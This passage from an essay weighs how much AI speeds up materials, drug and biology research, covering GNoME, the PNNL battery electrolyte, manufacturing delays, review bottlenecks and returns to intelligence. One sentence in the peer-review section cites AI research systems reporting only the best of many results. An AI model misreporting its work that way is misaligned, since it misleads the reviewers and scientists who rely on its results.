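Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, discuss a predicted compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, TbSmSeO₂, in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so in reality they would almost certainly mix at random. Random mixing of two elements in equal amounts adds k ln 2 of entropy per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 K (about 730 °C), this lowers the free energy by about 60 millielectronvolts (meV) per mixed position, or 24 meV per atom averaged over the whole compound.

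*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) counts 554,054 predicted structures within 1 meV per atom of the stability limit in one Google DeepMind dataset, so a small change in calculated energy could move many of them across that limit. The material made in the laboratory can also differ from the predicted one. MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for designing crystals, proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* reports that the compound was disordered when made in the laboratory.

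Reaction speed also matters. Atoms move slowly through solids, so a mixture of powders often turns into whichever crystal forms fastest and stays that way. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but lasts indefinitely, so a compound that fails the stability test may still be worth making. The energy calculation also doesn't provide a recipe for making the compounds that pass. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a stability calculation takes hours, while a synthesis attempt can take months.

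### How many GNoME crystals anyone has made

GNoME is a Google DeepMind system that proposes new crystals and predicts their stability. Merchant and Cubuk announced 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (November 2023), and considered 380,000 of them stable. Bisht and colleagues report that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time of publication, or about 1 in 3,000. These 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but not that it speeds up their discovery, because the chemists made them without its help. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* found another 17 that chemists had made more recently.

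The low numbers partly reflect how few chemists have tried. The A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, attempted 57 predicted compounds in 17 days and made 36, according to the corrected count in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. Results for four compounds were inconclusive. At that pace, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt 380,000 crystals, and a hundred would need about three years. The 63% success rate might be lower for other GNoME crystals, because the A-Lab chose its targets.

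Identifying the product is itself difficult. In *Author Correction*, the laboratory's researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledge concerns about whether X-ray diffraction had identified the structures unambiguously. The novelty of the compounds is also disputed, and *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds that disordered versions of 22 out of 35 had already been reported.

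Cheetham and Seshadri, two experimental chemists, examined the GNoME database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries depended on similar metals separating into ordered positions, as in TbSmSeO₂. This artificial ordering is probably common, because about a third of the database belonged to four low-symmetry types, while known crystals are usually more symmetrical.

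Many entries would also be impractical even if someone could make them. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the 384,870 entries. The GNoME paper suggested that some compounds could be used as lithium conductors, but Cheetham and Seshadri point out that these contain ions that usually break down at battery voltages. They think a compound should count as a material only once someone has shown that it does something useful, and nobody had done so for any of the entries.

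They examined only 250 entries from one part of the database and 10 random ones from the rest. They also said that the overall compositions were credible and the approach sound, so they were mostly criticizing the claim to have found new materials.

Chemists have since used some AI predictions in the laboratory. Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, reports that a team used GNoME's stability predictions to help make new chlorides containing four elements. The university magazine Helix describes another team that excluded crystals with rare or toxic elements from a list of AI predictions, targeted six crystals and reported one new compound made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Three years after the announcement, no GNoME crystal appears to have reached a commercial product, which is not surprising given how long new materials usually take to reach the market.

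### A battery material found in 80 hours

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, took one AI-screened material further than most. They were looking for a solid electrolyte, which carries ions between a battery's electrodes and could replace today's flammable liquids. Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (January 2024) said the work cut discovery from years to days.

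*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search. The researchers swapped elements in known crystals to produce 32.6 million candidates, and AI models predicted that 589,609 of these were stable. Further filters selected for ion movement and stability at battery voltages, and then for cost, softness and low density. This left 23 candidates, 18 with new compositions. About a thousand virtual machines did the work in under 80 hours.

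PNNL then tried to make four yttrium chlorides. Three of the attempts produced the same, already known form of Li₃YCl₆. In one of those three, ordered versions of the known form had a much higher calculated energy than the predicted form, but the synthesis still produced the known form. This is what one would expect from the argument about disorder.

The fourth compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, did seem to have the predicted structure, but its computed conductivity at room temperature was 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre, while the measured value was only 0.0022 even at 100 °C. Ions move more slowly at lower temperatures, and extrapolating from the measured trend suggests that the real conductivity at room temperature is several thousand times lower than predicted. Even the predicted value was too low, since developers usually want around 1 millisiemens per centimetre.

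Chen and colleagues describe the sodium–lithium series as viable for further development, which seems generous for this member of the series. Mixtures with more lithium conducted better, but those with the most lithium mainly had the structure of the known compound. Chen and colleagues also say that most known solid electrolytes would have failed the filters, so the filters may have removed better candidates.

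PNNL still got as far as working prototype batteries, which was unusual. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*, Shyue Ping Ong, a materials scientist who was not involved, praises the project for going "all the way from start to finish".

But a prototype is an early step. Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years* describes how a PNNL scientist ground the ingredients by hand, pressed them into a pellet the size of a small coin and heated it in a vacuum tube. This took at least 10 hours. The samples were sensitive to humidity, so the team handled them in boxes filled with argon. A factory would probably need very dry air. Hundreds of batteries still had to go through thousands of charging cycles. At four hours per cycle, 2,000 cycles take 11 months.

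Nearly three years after the announcement, there is no public sign of a product or a licensing deal for this material. The screening took 80 hours, which is 0.3% of the time that has passed since the announcement. It isn't clear whether PNNL is still testing the material or has given up on it.

PNNL did sign an agreement with Ampcera in 2025 to commercialize a different electrolyte, which PNNL scientists had developed in the laboratory. *PNNL and Ampcera to Commercialize All-Solid-State Battery Materials* (Risenmay and Brettman, 2025) reports that prototype cells had remained stable over 6,000 cycles. The partners still planned to spend the next year improving the material and scaling up production.

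### Lithium-ion cells and solar panels

Older materials also took many years to get from discovery to market. In 1980, John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported that lithium cobalt oxide could serve as a battery's positive electrode. Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells in 1991, after other researchers had found a safe negative electrode and engineers had worked out how to mass-produce the cells. Suppose finding the oxide had taken three years and AI had cut this to a week. The whole process would have taken 11 years instead of 14, a speed-up of less than 1.3x.

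Perovskite solar cells took 15 years to go from the first report to a commercial shipment. Researchers in Japan reported the first cell in 2009, with an efficiency of 3.8%. Laboratory cells passed 20% by 2015, but Oxford PV made the first commercial shipment of panels containing perovskite only in 2024. Much of the work in between went into coating large areas evenly and making the cells survive heat and moisture. Durability matters because these panels have to compete with silicon ones that often come with 25-year warranties.

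These cases are fast compared with the timeline in the Bezos Earth Fund's *From Accidents to Acceleration*, which says that energy technologies often take 30 years or more to reach the market and another 20 to become widespread. Solid-state batteries may fit that timeline better. Pasternack's Scientific American article *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* reports that they are finally leaving the laboratory, and that two US companies are pursuing rival manufacturing methods. Researchers have known of good solid electrolytes for years, so a longer list of candidates may not help much.

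### How buyers qualify a material

Before using a new material in a product that could fail dangerously, buyers need to know how much the material's properties vary. For some critical aircraft parts, for example, engineers use a strength that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material exceeds. The simplest way to find one is to test n samples and take the lowest result. This result is too high only if all n samples come from the strongest 99% of the material. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 samples. The samples should come from several production batches, so the manufacturer has to settle on a process first. If it later changes the process, it may have to repeat many of the tests.

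A battery buyer also has to know how long the cells last, and AI can shorten some tests of this. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes work by Attia and colleagues, who trained a model to predict a cell's lifetime from its first charging cycles. Using this model to choose tests and end them early, they searched 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days. Testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

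This shortens the wait for results, but the early prediction has the same weakness as a surrogate endpoint in medicine. A model trained on one kind of cell may miss the way a new chemistry fails after three years, so a carmaker would still want some full-length tests. Good results for one property can also mislead. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes another project in which robots searched for electrolytes with high conductivity. The researchers then tested the electrolytes in whole cells, because conductivity alone doesn't determine a battery's performance.

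### Making a medicine the same way every time

The first few grams of a drug usually come from a route that chemists chose for speed. Process chemists then look for a route that is cheap, safe and reliable in large tanks. The number of steps matters a lot because losses multiply. If each step of a 12-step route converts 80% of the material, only 7% reaches the end. If each step converts 90%, 28% does.

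A reaction that gives off heat is also much harder to cool in a larger tank, because a tank with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface. Chemists may have to add ingredients slowly or change the solvent, either of which can alter the impurities.

Even an established process can go wrong. Abbott launched the HIV drug ritonavir in 1996. Two years later, capsules began to fail quality tests because the drug had started to crystallise in a more stable form that dissolved much less easily. Abbott had to stop selling the capsules and supply a liquid while it developed a new version. Nobody had known that the other form existed, so a good model for predicting crystal forms might have prevented this particular manufacturing problem.

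Proteins such as antibodies are harder to control, because living cells make them and attach sugars that vary with growing conditions. In 2006 the FDA approved Genzyme's enzyme for the rare muscle disorder Pompe disease, Myozyme, which was then made in 160-litre tanks. When Genzyme moved to 2,000-litre tanks, the intended protein stayed the same but the attached sugars changed slightly, and in 2008 the FDA decided that the result was a different product that needed its own application. It approved this version in 2010 under the name Lumizyme.

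Manufacturing often delays a drug less than these cases suggest, because companies develop the manufacturing process during the trials. For example, regulators normally expect an application to include at least 12 months of shelf-life data from three batches, but a company can collect this during Phase 3. AI that shortened process development would therefore mostly save money. It would save time only if the process was not ready by the end of the trials, or if patients needed far more of the drug than the factories could make.

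### The shortage of GLP-1 drugs

Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. The FDA approved Wegovy in June 2021, and demand soon exceeded supply. That December, a contractor that filled Wegovy syringes stopped work because of quality problems. The FDA listed semaglutide as in shortage in 2022 and did not declare the shortage over until February 2025. Eli Lilly's rival drug tirzepatide was in shortage from late 2022 until late 2024.

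Predicting a better molecule by computer would not have shortened these delays, because both companies already had effective, approved drugs and an enormous market. In 2023, Novo Nordisk restricted US supplies of Wegovy's starter doses so that existing patients could continue treatment, which left new patients waiting to start.

Expanding supply was slow even with plenty of money. In 2024, Novo Nordisk announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina for filling syringes and injection pens, which it expected to finish between 2027 and 2029. Its parent company also bought the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and sold three of its filling sites to Novo Nordisk. Although the buildings already existed, Novo Nordisk expected the sites to start adding to its capacity in 2026, about two years after it announced the deal.

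The choice of molecule can make such shortages less likely. Lilly's orforglipron acts on the same receptor but is a small molecule in a pill, so it needs no sterile syringes or injection pens. By the end of 2024, before the drug's first Phase 3 results, Lilly had built up nearly $550 million of stock for future launches, much of it orforglipron. A design model that accounted for ease of manufacture as well as binding might therefore improve supply, even if it did not shorten the trials.

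### Predicting recipes and improving processes

Several groups now train models to predict whether chemists can make a given crystal, and sometimes how. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports one of the more useful tests, because it includes failures. Of the 16 samples the researchers analysed, seven contained the intended compound, two had the right composition but a different crystal structure, and seven failed. A 44% success rate is good for predicted crystals, but with so few samples the true rate could be from 20% to 70%. The test also had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the model helped.

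*Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) offers weaker evidence. Its model gave high scores to two compounds that other groups then made in 2025. These two successes are encouraging but reveal little about how many other high-scoring compounds chemists would fail to make.

The shortage of published failures limits these models too. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that this is one reason AI needs to be combined with chemical knowledge. Unpublished records can help. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on a laboratory's failed experiments chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

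The gains are clearer when chemists already know how to make the product and want to improve the process. In 2025, chemists at Roche and the Swiss university EPFL reported using machine learning to choose batches of reactions for a robotic system. In one case, they took four weeks to find better conditions for a step in making a drug, whereas an earlier effort had taken six months. The conditions also worked at larger scale. The 40% reduction in the cost of cell-free protein achieved with GPT-5 is a similar result.

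Scaling up remains much less automated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a robotic system that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting perovskite crystals and then increased the scale 30-fold. Going from one gram to one tonne is a million-fold increase, and few laboratories can afford trial batches of that size. AI can reduce the number of trial batches, but each one still takes time and money.

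AI seems most likely to help with finding a recipe and making it reliable, where each experiment is fairly small and quick. Building a factory and testing a product over its lifetime depend more on capital and time. Companies can avoid some of the delay by building before they know whether the product will succeed. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and is worthless without the drug, while having it ready at approval is worth an extra $500 million. Building before the Phase 3 results is worthwhile only if the drug has more than a two-thirds chance of success. At the average Phase 3 success rate of about 58%, the company should wait, but at the 84% rate for osteoporosis drugs, it should build. A predictor that reliably raised the chance of success could therefore bring a drug to more patients sooner, even if the trial took just as long.

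## Whether scientists can judge and absorb the output

A prediction can also stall because nobody has time to look at it properly. Someone has to decide whether it is worth testing, judge whether the result is right, and fit the result into the field's existing knowledge. All eight biomedical researchers in the survey described earlier rated these three tasks, together called absorption, as at least a moderate limit.

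*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a case in which scientists were able to judge and use AI output. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but didn't know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold then supplied the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed this by experiment. The structure was one of hundreds of millions in a public database, and it was useful to this team because they had already spent years on the problem.

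### What confidence scores can decide

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A biologist interested in one part of a protein can check the scores there and do an experiment if they are low. The scores correlate strongly with real accuracy on structures that were not in the training data. Google DeepMind thinks the scores are part of why scientists value AlphaFold.

Even high-confidence predictions can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 predicted and experimental structures, which estimated that about 10% of the amino acids predicted with very high confidence were meaningfully misplaced. Suppose a drug touches 20 of these amino acids. If errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were in the right place would be 12% (0.9²⁰). Errors probably cluster, so the real chance should be considerably higher, but a chemist would still be wise to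 get an experimental structure before spending much money.

The score also applies only to the shape AlphaFold predicts, which is usually the protein's default shape. Many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein, so a prediction can be accurate for a shape that doesn't matter to the project.

Scores like these are harder to produce for broader hypotheses. Google DeepMind calls calibrated confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem. Even with good probabilities, scientists deciding what to test would also need to estimate how much each result would be worth. For example, an experiment with a 5% chance of a result worth 20 units has twice the expected value of an equally expensive one with a 50% chance of a result worth 1 unit (1.0 against 0.5). If the less likely result were worth only 5 units, the first experiment would have half the expected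 value of the second.

The economist Mihai Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses, but *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with him, identifies this kind of trade-off as the hard part. Agrawal and colleagues expect such judgement to remain difficult for AI for about ten years, but they assumed this in their model and did not test it, and AI has been improving quickly.

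### When predictions arrive faster than people can assess them

Suppose a research group can assess 10 predictions a week. In the simplest queue model, predictions arrive at random, some take much longer to assess than others, and the group handles them one at a time. Then:

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (number the group can assess per week − number arriving per week)

| Predictions arriving per week | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number waiting or under assessment |
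|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 11 | Keeps growing | Grows by about 1 a week |

If the number of predictions rises from 5 to 9 a week, the group can still keep up, but the average time from a prediction's arrival until the group finishes with it becomes five times as long. This is because predictions sometimes arrive in bunches, and a group with only 10% of its time to spare takes a long time to clear them. At 11 a week, the group never catches up and has a backlog of about 50 after a year.

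If the group used confidence scores to quickly discard a third of its 11 weekly predictions, about 7.3 a week would remain and the average time would fall to about 0.4 weeks. This would also discard some good predictions.

When research groups have more output than they can review, they usually skim it or stop reading rather than let the queue keep growing. So I expect overload to lead mainly to missed mistakes and ignored good ideas, which are much harder to measure than a long wait for review.

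### What 637 scientists reported

The best survey evidence comes from Codreanu and colleagues, who asked 637 scientists in the US and UK how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection.

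These results fit the queue example, but they don't show how much the backlogs grew or whether AI was the cause. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. A longer list isn't necessarily bad, since a scientist who can run five experiments a year is better off choosing from 50 good ideas than from 10, provided choosing doesn't take too long.

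Checking AI's output takes up part of the time it saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves 7 hours a week, the survey's average, and spends a quarter of that on checking still gains more than 5 hours. Checking is a greater burden when it requires a new experiment, and Gamble reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking.

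Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise. This is reassuring because difficult answers need the most scrutiny. For the other two thirds, it is unclear whether the academics checked the answer elsewhere, trusted it or threw it away.

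### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

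On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what authors with advanced AI should be allowed to do. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that October. This was 4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years.

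One month is too short to judge the policy, but a large fall in submissions was never likely, because the limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. If thousands of scientists each go from one paper a year to two, their submissions double without anyone exceeding the limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to the time its volunteers have. Scientists with AI tools and automated laboratories, Avasthi argues, can now get from a question to a result in days, and their work is still human science. The complaint is reasonable as applied to a fixed limit, because such a limit treats a careful scientist with three good papers like someone posting three bad ones. But removing the limit wouldn't give anyone more time to read. The submission figures are also poor evidence of faster discovery, since AI makes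 a paper easier to write whether or not it contains a discovery.

### What AlphaFold changed in biology

AlphaFold provides better evidence about absorption, because its predictions became public on a known date, in July 2021. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024 and found no slowdown after the release, which suggests that the predictions did not replace experiments. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so scientists were also starting new projects, not only finishing old ones.

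Many structural biologists used AlphaFold to help with their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers work out a protein's structure from how its crystal scatters X-rays. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for other proteins. The gap later fell below 10 points because they could start from a prediction. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), Google DeepMind's own review, counts about 850 deposited structures up to January 2023 that came with a paper using AlphaFold.

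It is less clear that all of these experiments were still worth doing. Hill and Stein note that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they are trained for, even if its value has fallen. But leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate, which suggests other scientists still wanted them.

To measure AlphaFold's effects outside structural biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that didn't. AlphaFold provided much new information only about the proteins without one. Across 546,646 proteins, basic research on these proteins rose 15–40% relative to research on the others. Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, although the estimate is noisy and companies don't publish much of this work.

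This benefit is real but modest compared with the improvement in prediction. A structure that might have cost $100,000 and taken months became nearly free, and over the next three years research on the affected proteins grew by tens of per cent relative to research on other proteins. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of the other proteins, so total research could have risen by less. Drug research showed no response, as one would expect if biologists first have to find out what a protein does in a disease.

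*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared 530,495 proteins by the share of each that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, it estimates that AlphaFold raised experimental deposits by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase. The new deposits more often showed a protein in another shape or bound to another molecule, and less often showed a new type of fold.

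The 41% rise for well-predicted proteins and the flat total that Hill and Stein found can both be right, because Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other, and work may have shifted between them. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found structural biologists moving away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) presents AlphaFold as a case of AI widening scientific attention.

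Part of the dispute is over whether to count papers or first structures of proteins. Biologists can write more papers about unsolved proteins without solving more of them, because a predicted structure is often good enough for their purpose. This saves them money but leaves later predictors with fewer unusual structures to train on. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little incentive to solve such structures, since much of the benefit goes to whoever builds the next AI system.

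### More papers, fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked beyond AlphaFold for a similar effect across the natural sciences, using 41.3 million papers (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with about a 5% narrower range of topics.

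The threefold difference is probably much larger than AI's true effect, because productive, well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small, but it has a plausible cause, since AI works best where there is already plenty of data. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition, so AI may narrow research in some ways and broaden it in others.

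Claims of large productivity gains in this area deserve particular care. In May 2025, MIT disowned a widely discussed paper by a former doctoral student that reported big gains from AI in a materials laboratory. The university said it had no confidence in the data.

### Predictions that nobody can explain

Suppose a model correctly predicts which molecules will kill a bacterium, and nobody knows why. Scientists disagree about how much that adds to science.

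Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that science exists partly to produce human understanding, so a correct answer is not enough. They cite a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law also covers tides, falling objects and spacecraft, but predicting orbits accurately gives little reason to trust the model on any of these. Similarly, they write, a model can predict rain well by relying on seasonal patterns in its training data, then fail when the climate changes.

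Scientists and doctors have often made good use of things they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton built on that description to explain them. But Kepler's laws fit on a single page, and a neural network with millions of parameters is much harder to build a theory from.

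A prediction can also be useful as a clue. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how Krenn and colleagues distinguish three possible roles for AI: a computational microscope, a source of inspiration, and an agent that itself understands. AlphaFold is mostly a microscope. It doesn't explain how a protein folds, but Pauli's team used a structure it predicted to help explain fertilisation.

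I think an explanation for a prediction is most valuable in fields where testing the prediction takes longest. A laboratory that can test every molecule in a day can use the ones that work and leave the explanation for later. But when each test is a five-year trial, researchers have to decide what to do without one, and an explanation helps them tell which earlier results still apply. It also helps a company decide, after a failure, whether to change the dose, the molecule or the target.

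### Making checking cheaper

Formal proofs are unusually easy to check because software such as Lean does it automatically. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and then absorb the result by working out why the proof succeeds and whether it matters. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

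Other computational fields can automate some of their checks, for example by running a program on test cases or comparing a simulation with known data. Gamble notes that these fields can complete the whole cycle on a computer, though they may still lack computing power or good benchmarks.

AI could also help peer reviewers. Google DeepMind recommends trying agents first on fairly objective tasks such as finding errors, and says that many organisations ban AI in reviewing although reviewers widely use it in secret. It gives no measurements of how much time agents would save or how many errors they would miss. An author and a reviewer who use the same model may overlook the same mistake. Channing and Ghosh also cite evidence that AI research systems can make errors that are hard to spot in the final output, such as reporting only the best of many results, so reviewers need more than the finished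 paper.

If AI let reviewers handle 50% more papers, but submissions kept doubling every two years as arXiv's have, the extra capacity would be used up in about 14 months. Journals and funders will probably also have to change what they ask people to review. The UK's Medical Research Council, for example, has brought back interviews for shortlisted grant applicants, now that good writing is a weaker sign of a good proposal.

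Training might help with all three tasks. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% felt adequately trained. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are expert in using it.

Judging AI output is a different skill from using AI, and relying on AI too early could make that judgement harder to learn. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate students may need periods of work without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. This would slow students down at first, but it could be worthwhile if experienced judgement is scarcer than ideas by the time they run their own laboratories.

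## What extra intelligence is worth when experiments are scarce

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra research output that a little more thinking yields while laboratories, patients and time stay the same. If this return is high, smarter AI could speed up science a lot with existing equipment, but if it is low, most of the benefit will have to wait for more or faster experiments.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that extra intelligence helps less when something else it depends on, such as experiments, is scarce. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there are no spare planes.

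### What would limit a very intelligent AI

The essay is about an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei lists five things that could still hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
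- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and they are often slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

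Amodei regards only the physical laws as absolute constraints. The other constraints should loosen over time, because the AI can work on them. It might develop a cell-based method that replaces an animal experiment, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to run trials with less bureaucracy. The return to intelligence could therefore be low in the first year and much higher over ten years. Amodei doesn't estimate how long each constraint would take to loosen, which matters a lot for his forecast.

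Amodei bases that forecast, of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10, on the idea that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often as scientists do now. He thinks that roughly one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend mostly on talent. The same few scientists often make several of them, and many came years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

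This is good evidence that ideas are sometimes the scarce input, but the 25 years probably overstate how much time better thinking would have saved. Biologists learned only in the mid-2000s that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, after they searched sequence databases and found pieces of virus DNA in it. Those databases held very little in the 1980s, so a brilliant AI would have had to wait for the data or arrange to collect it. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories than their colleagues.

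Amodei doesn't expect biology to go 100 times faster, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce. Suppose a cure takes five rounds of experiments that each last a year. It would take at least five years however much an AI thought between rounds, but an AI with enough laboratories could work on a thousand cures at once. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. His forecast also depends on his view, discussed earlier, that trials could shrink to about a year.

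### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A simple one for research has two inputs. Thinking covers reading, planning and analysis, and physical work covers everything that happens in laboratories and clinics:

output = (0.7 × thinkingʳ + 0.3 × physical workʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

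Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. The weight on thinking is 0.7, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes thinking^0.7 × physical work^0.3.

The table shows how many times output rises if thinking increases and physical work stays at 1:

| Elasticity | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
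|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 37 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 53 | No limit |

With 100 times as much thinking, research output rises about 25-fold if the elasticity is 1, but only about 3.3-fold if it is 0.5. In the second case, even infinite thinking can't raise output more than 3.33-fold (1 ÷ 0.3), and the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which thinking takes up 70% of the time.

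Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the gain, but the ceiling isn't always low. At an elasticity of 0.75 it is 37, which would be an extraordinary acceleration. So the size of the gain depends on how severe a bottleneck physical work is, not just on whether it is one.

The marginal return to thinking can also fall as thinking becomes more abundant. At the start, 1% more thinking adds about 0.7% to output, whatever the elasticity. After a 100-fold increase, another 1% still adds about 0.7% if the elasticity is 1, but only about 0.02% if it is 0.5. A laboratory with the lower elasticity would then have almost no use for a smarter AI unless the AI could also change how the laboratory did experiments.

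*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model with many research tasks, where people do some and machines do the others. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the research budget. If machines account for 10% of spending, making them 10% better makes progress about 1% faster. With bottlenecks, this effect shrinks as the machines improve and grows as they take over more tasks. Teaching AI to do a new task can therefore be worth more than making it better at a task it already does well.

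### Where the 0.7 comes from

The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending, according to US National Science Foundation figures, and the paper uses this share as the weight on thinking. The paper assumes an elasticity of 1.

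It also assumes that researchers get in each other's way, so that 100 times the research effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. On these assumptions, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking if physical work stays fixed, compared with about 22 times if thinking were the only input. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because even the paper's conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

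The elasticity matters far more. If it were 0.5, the ten-million-fold increase would raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years, unless physical work also increased. A footnote in the paper uses a less favourable formula, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because they have to wait for experiments. The same increase in thinking then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. According to the footnote, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" under that formula.

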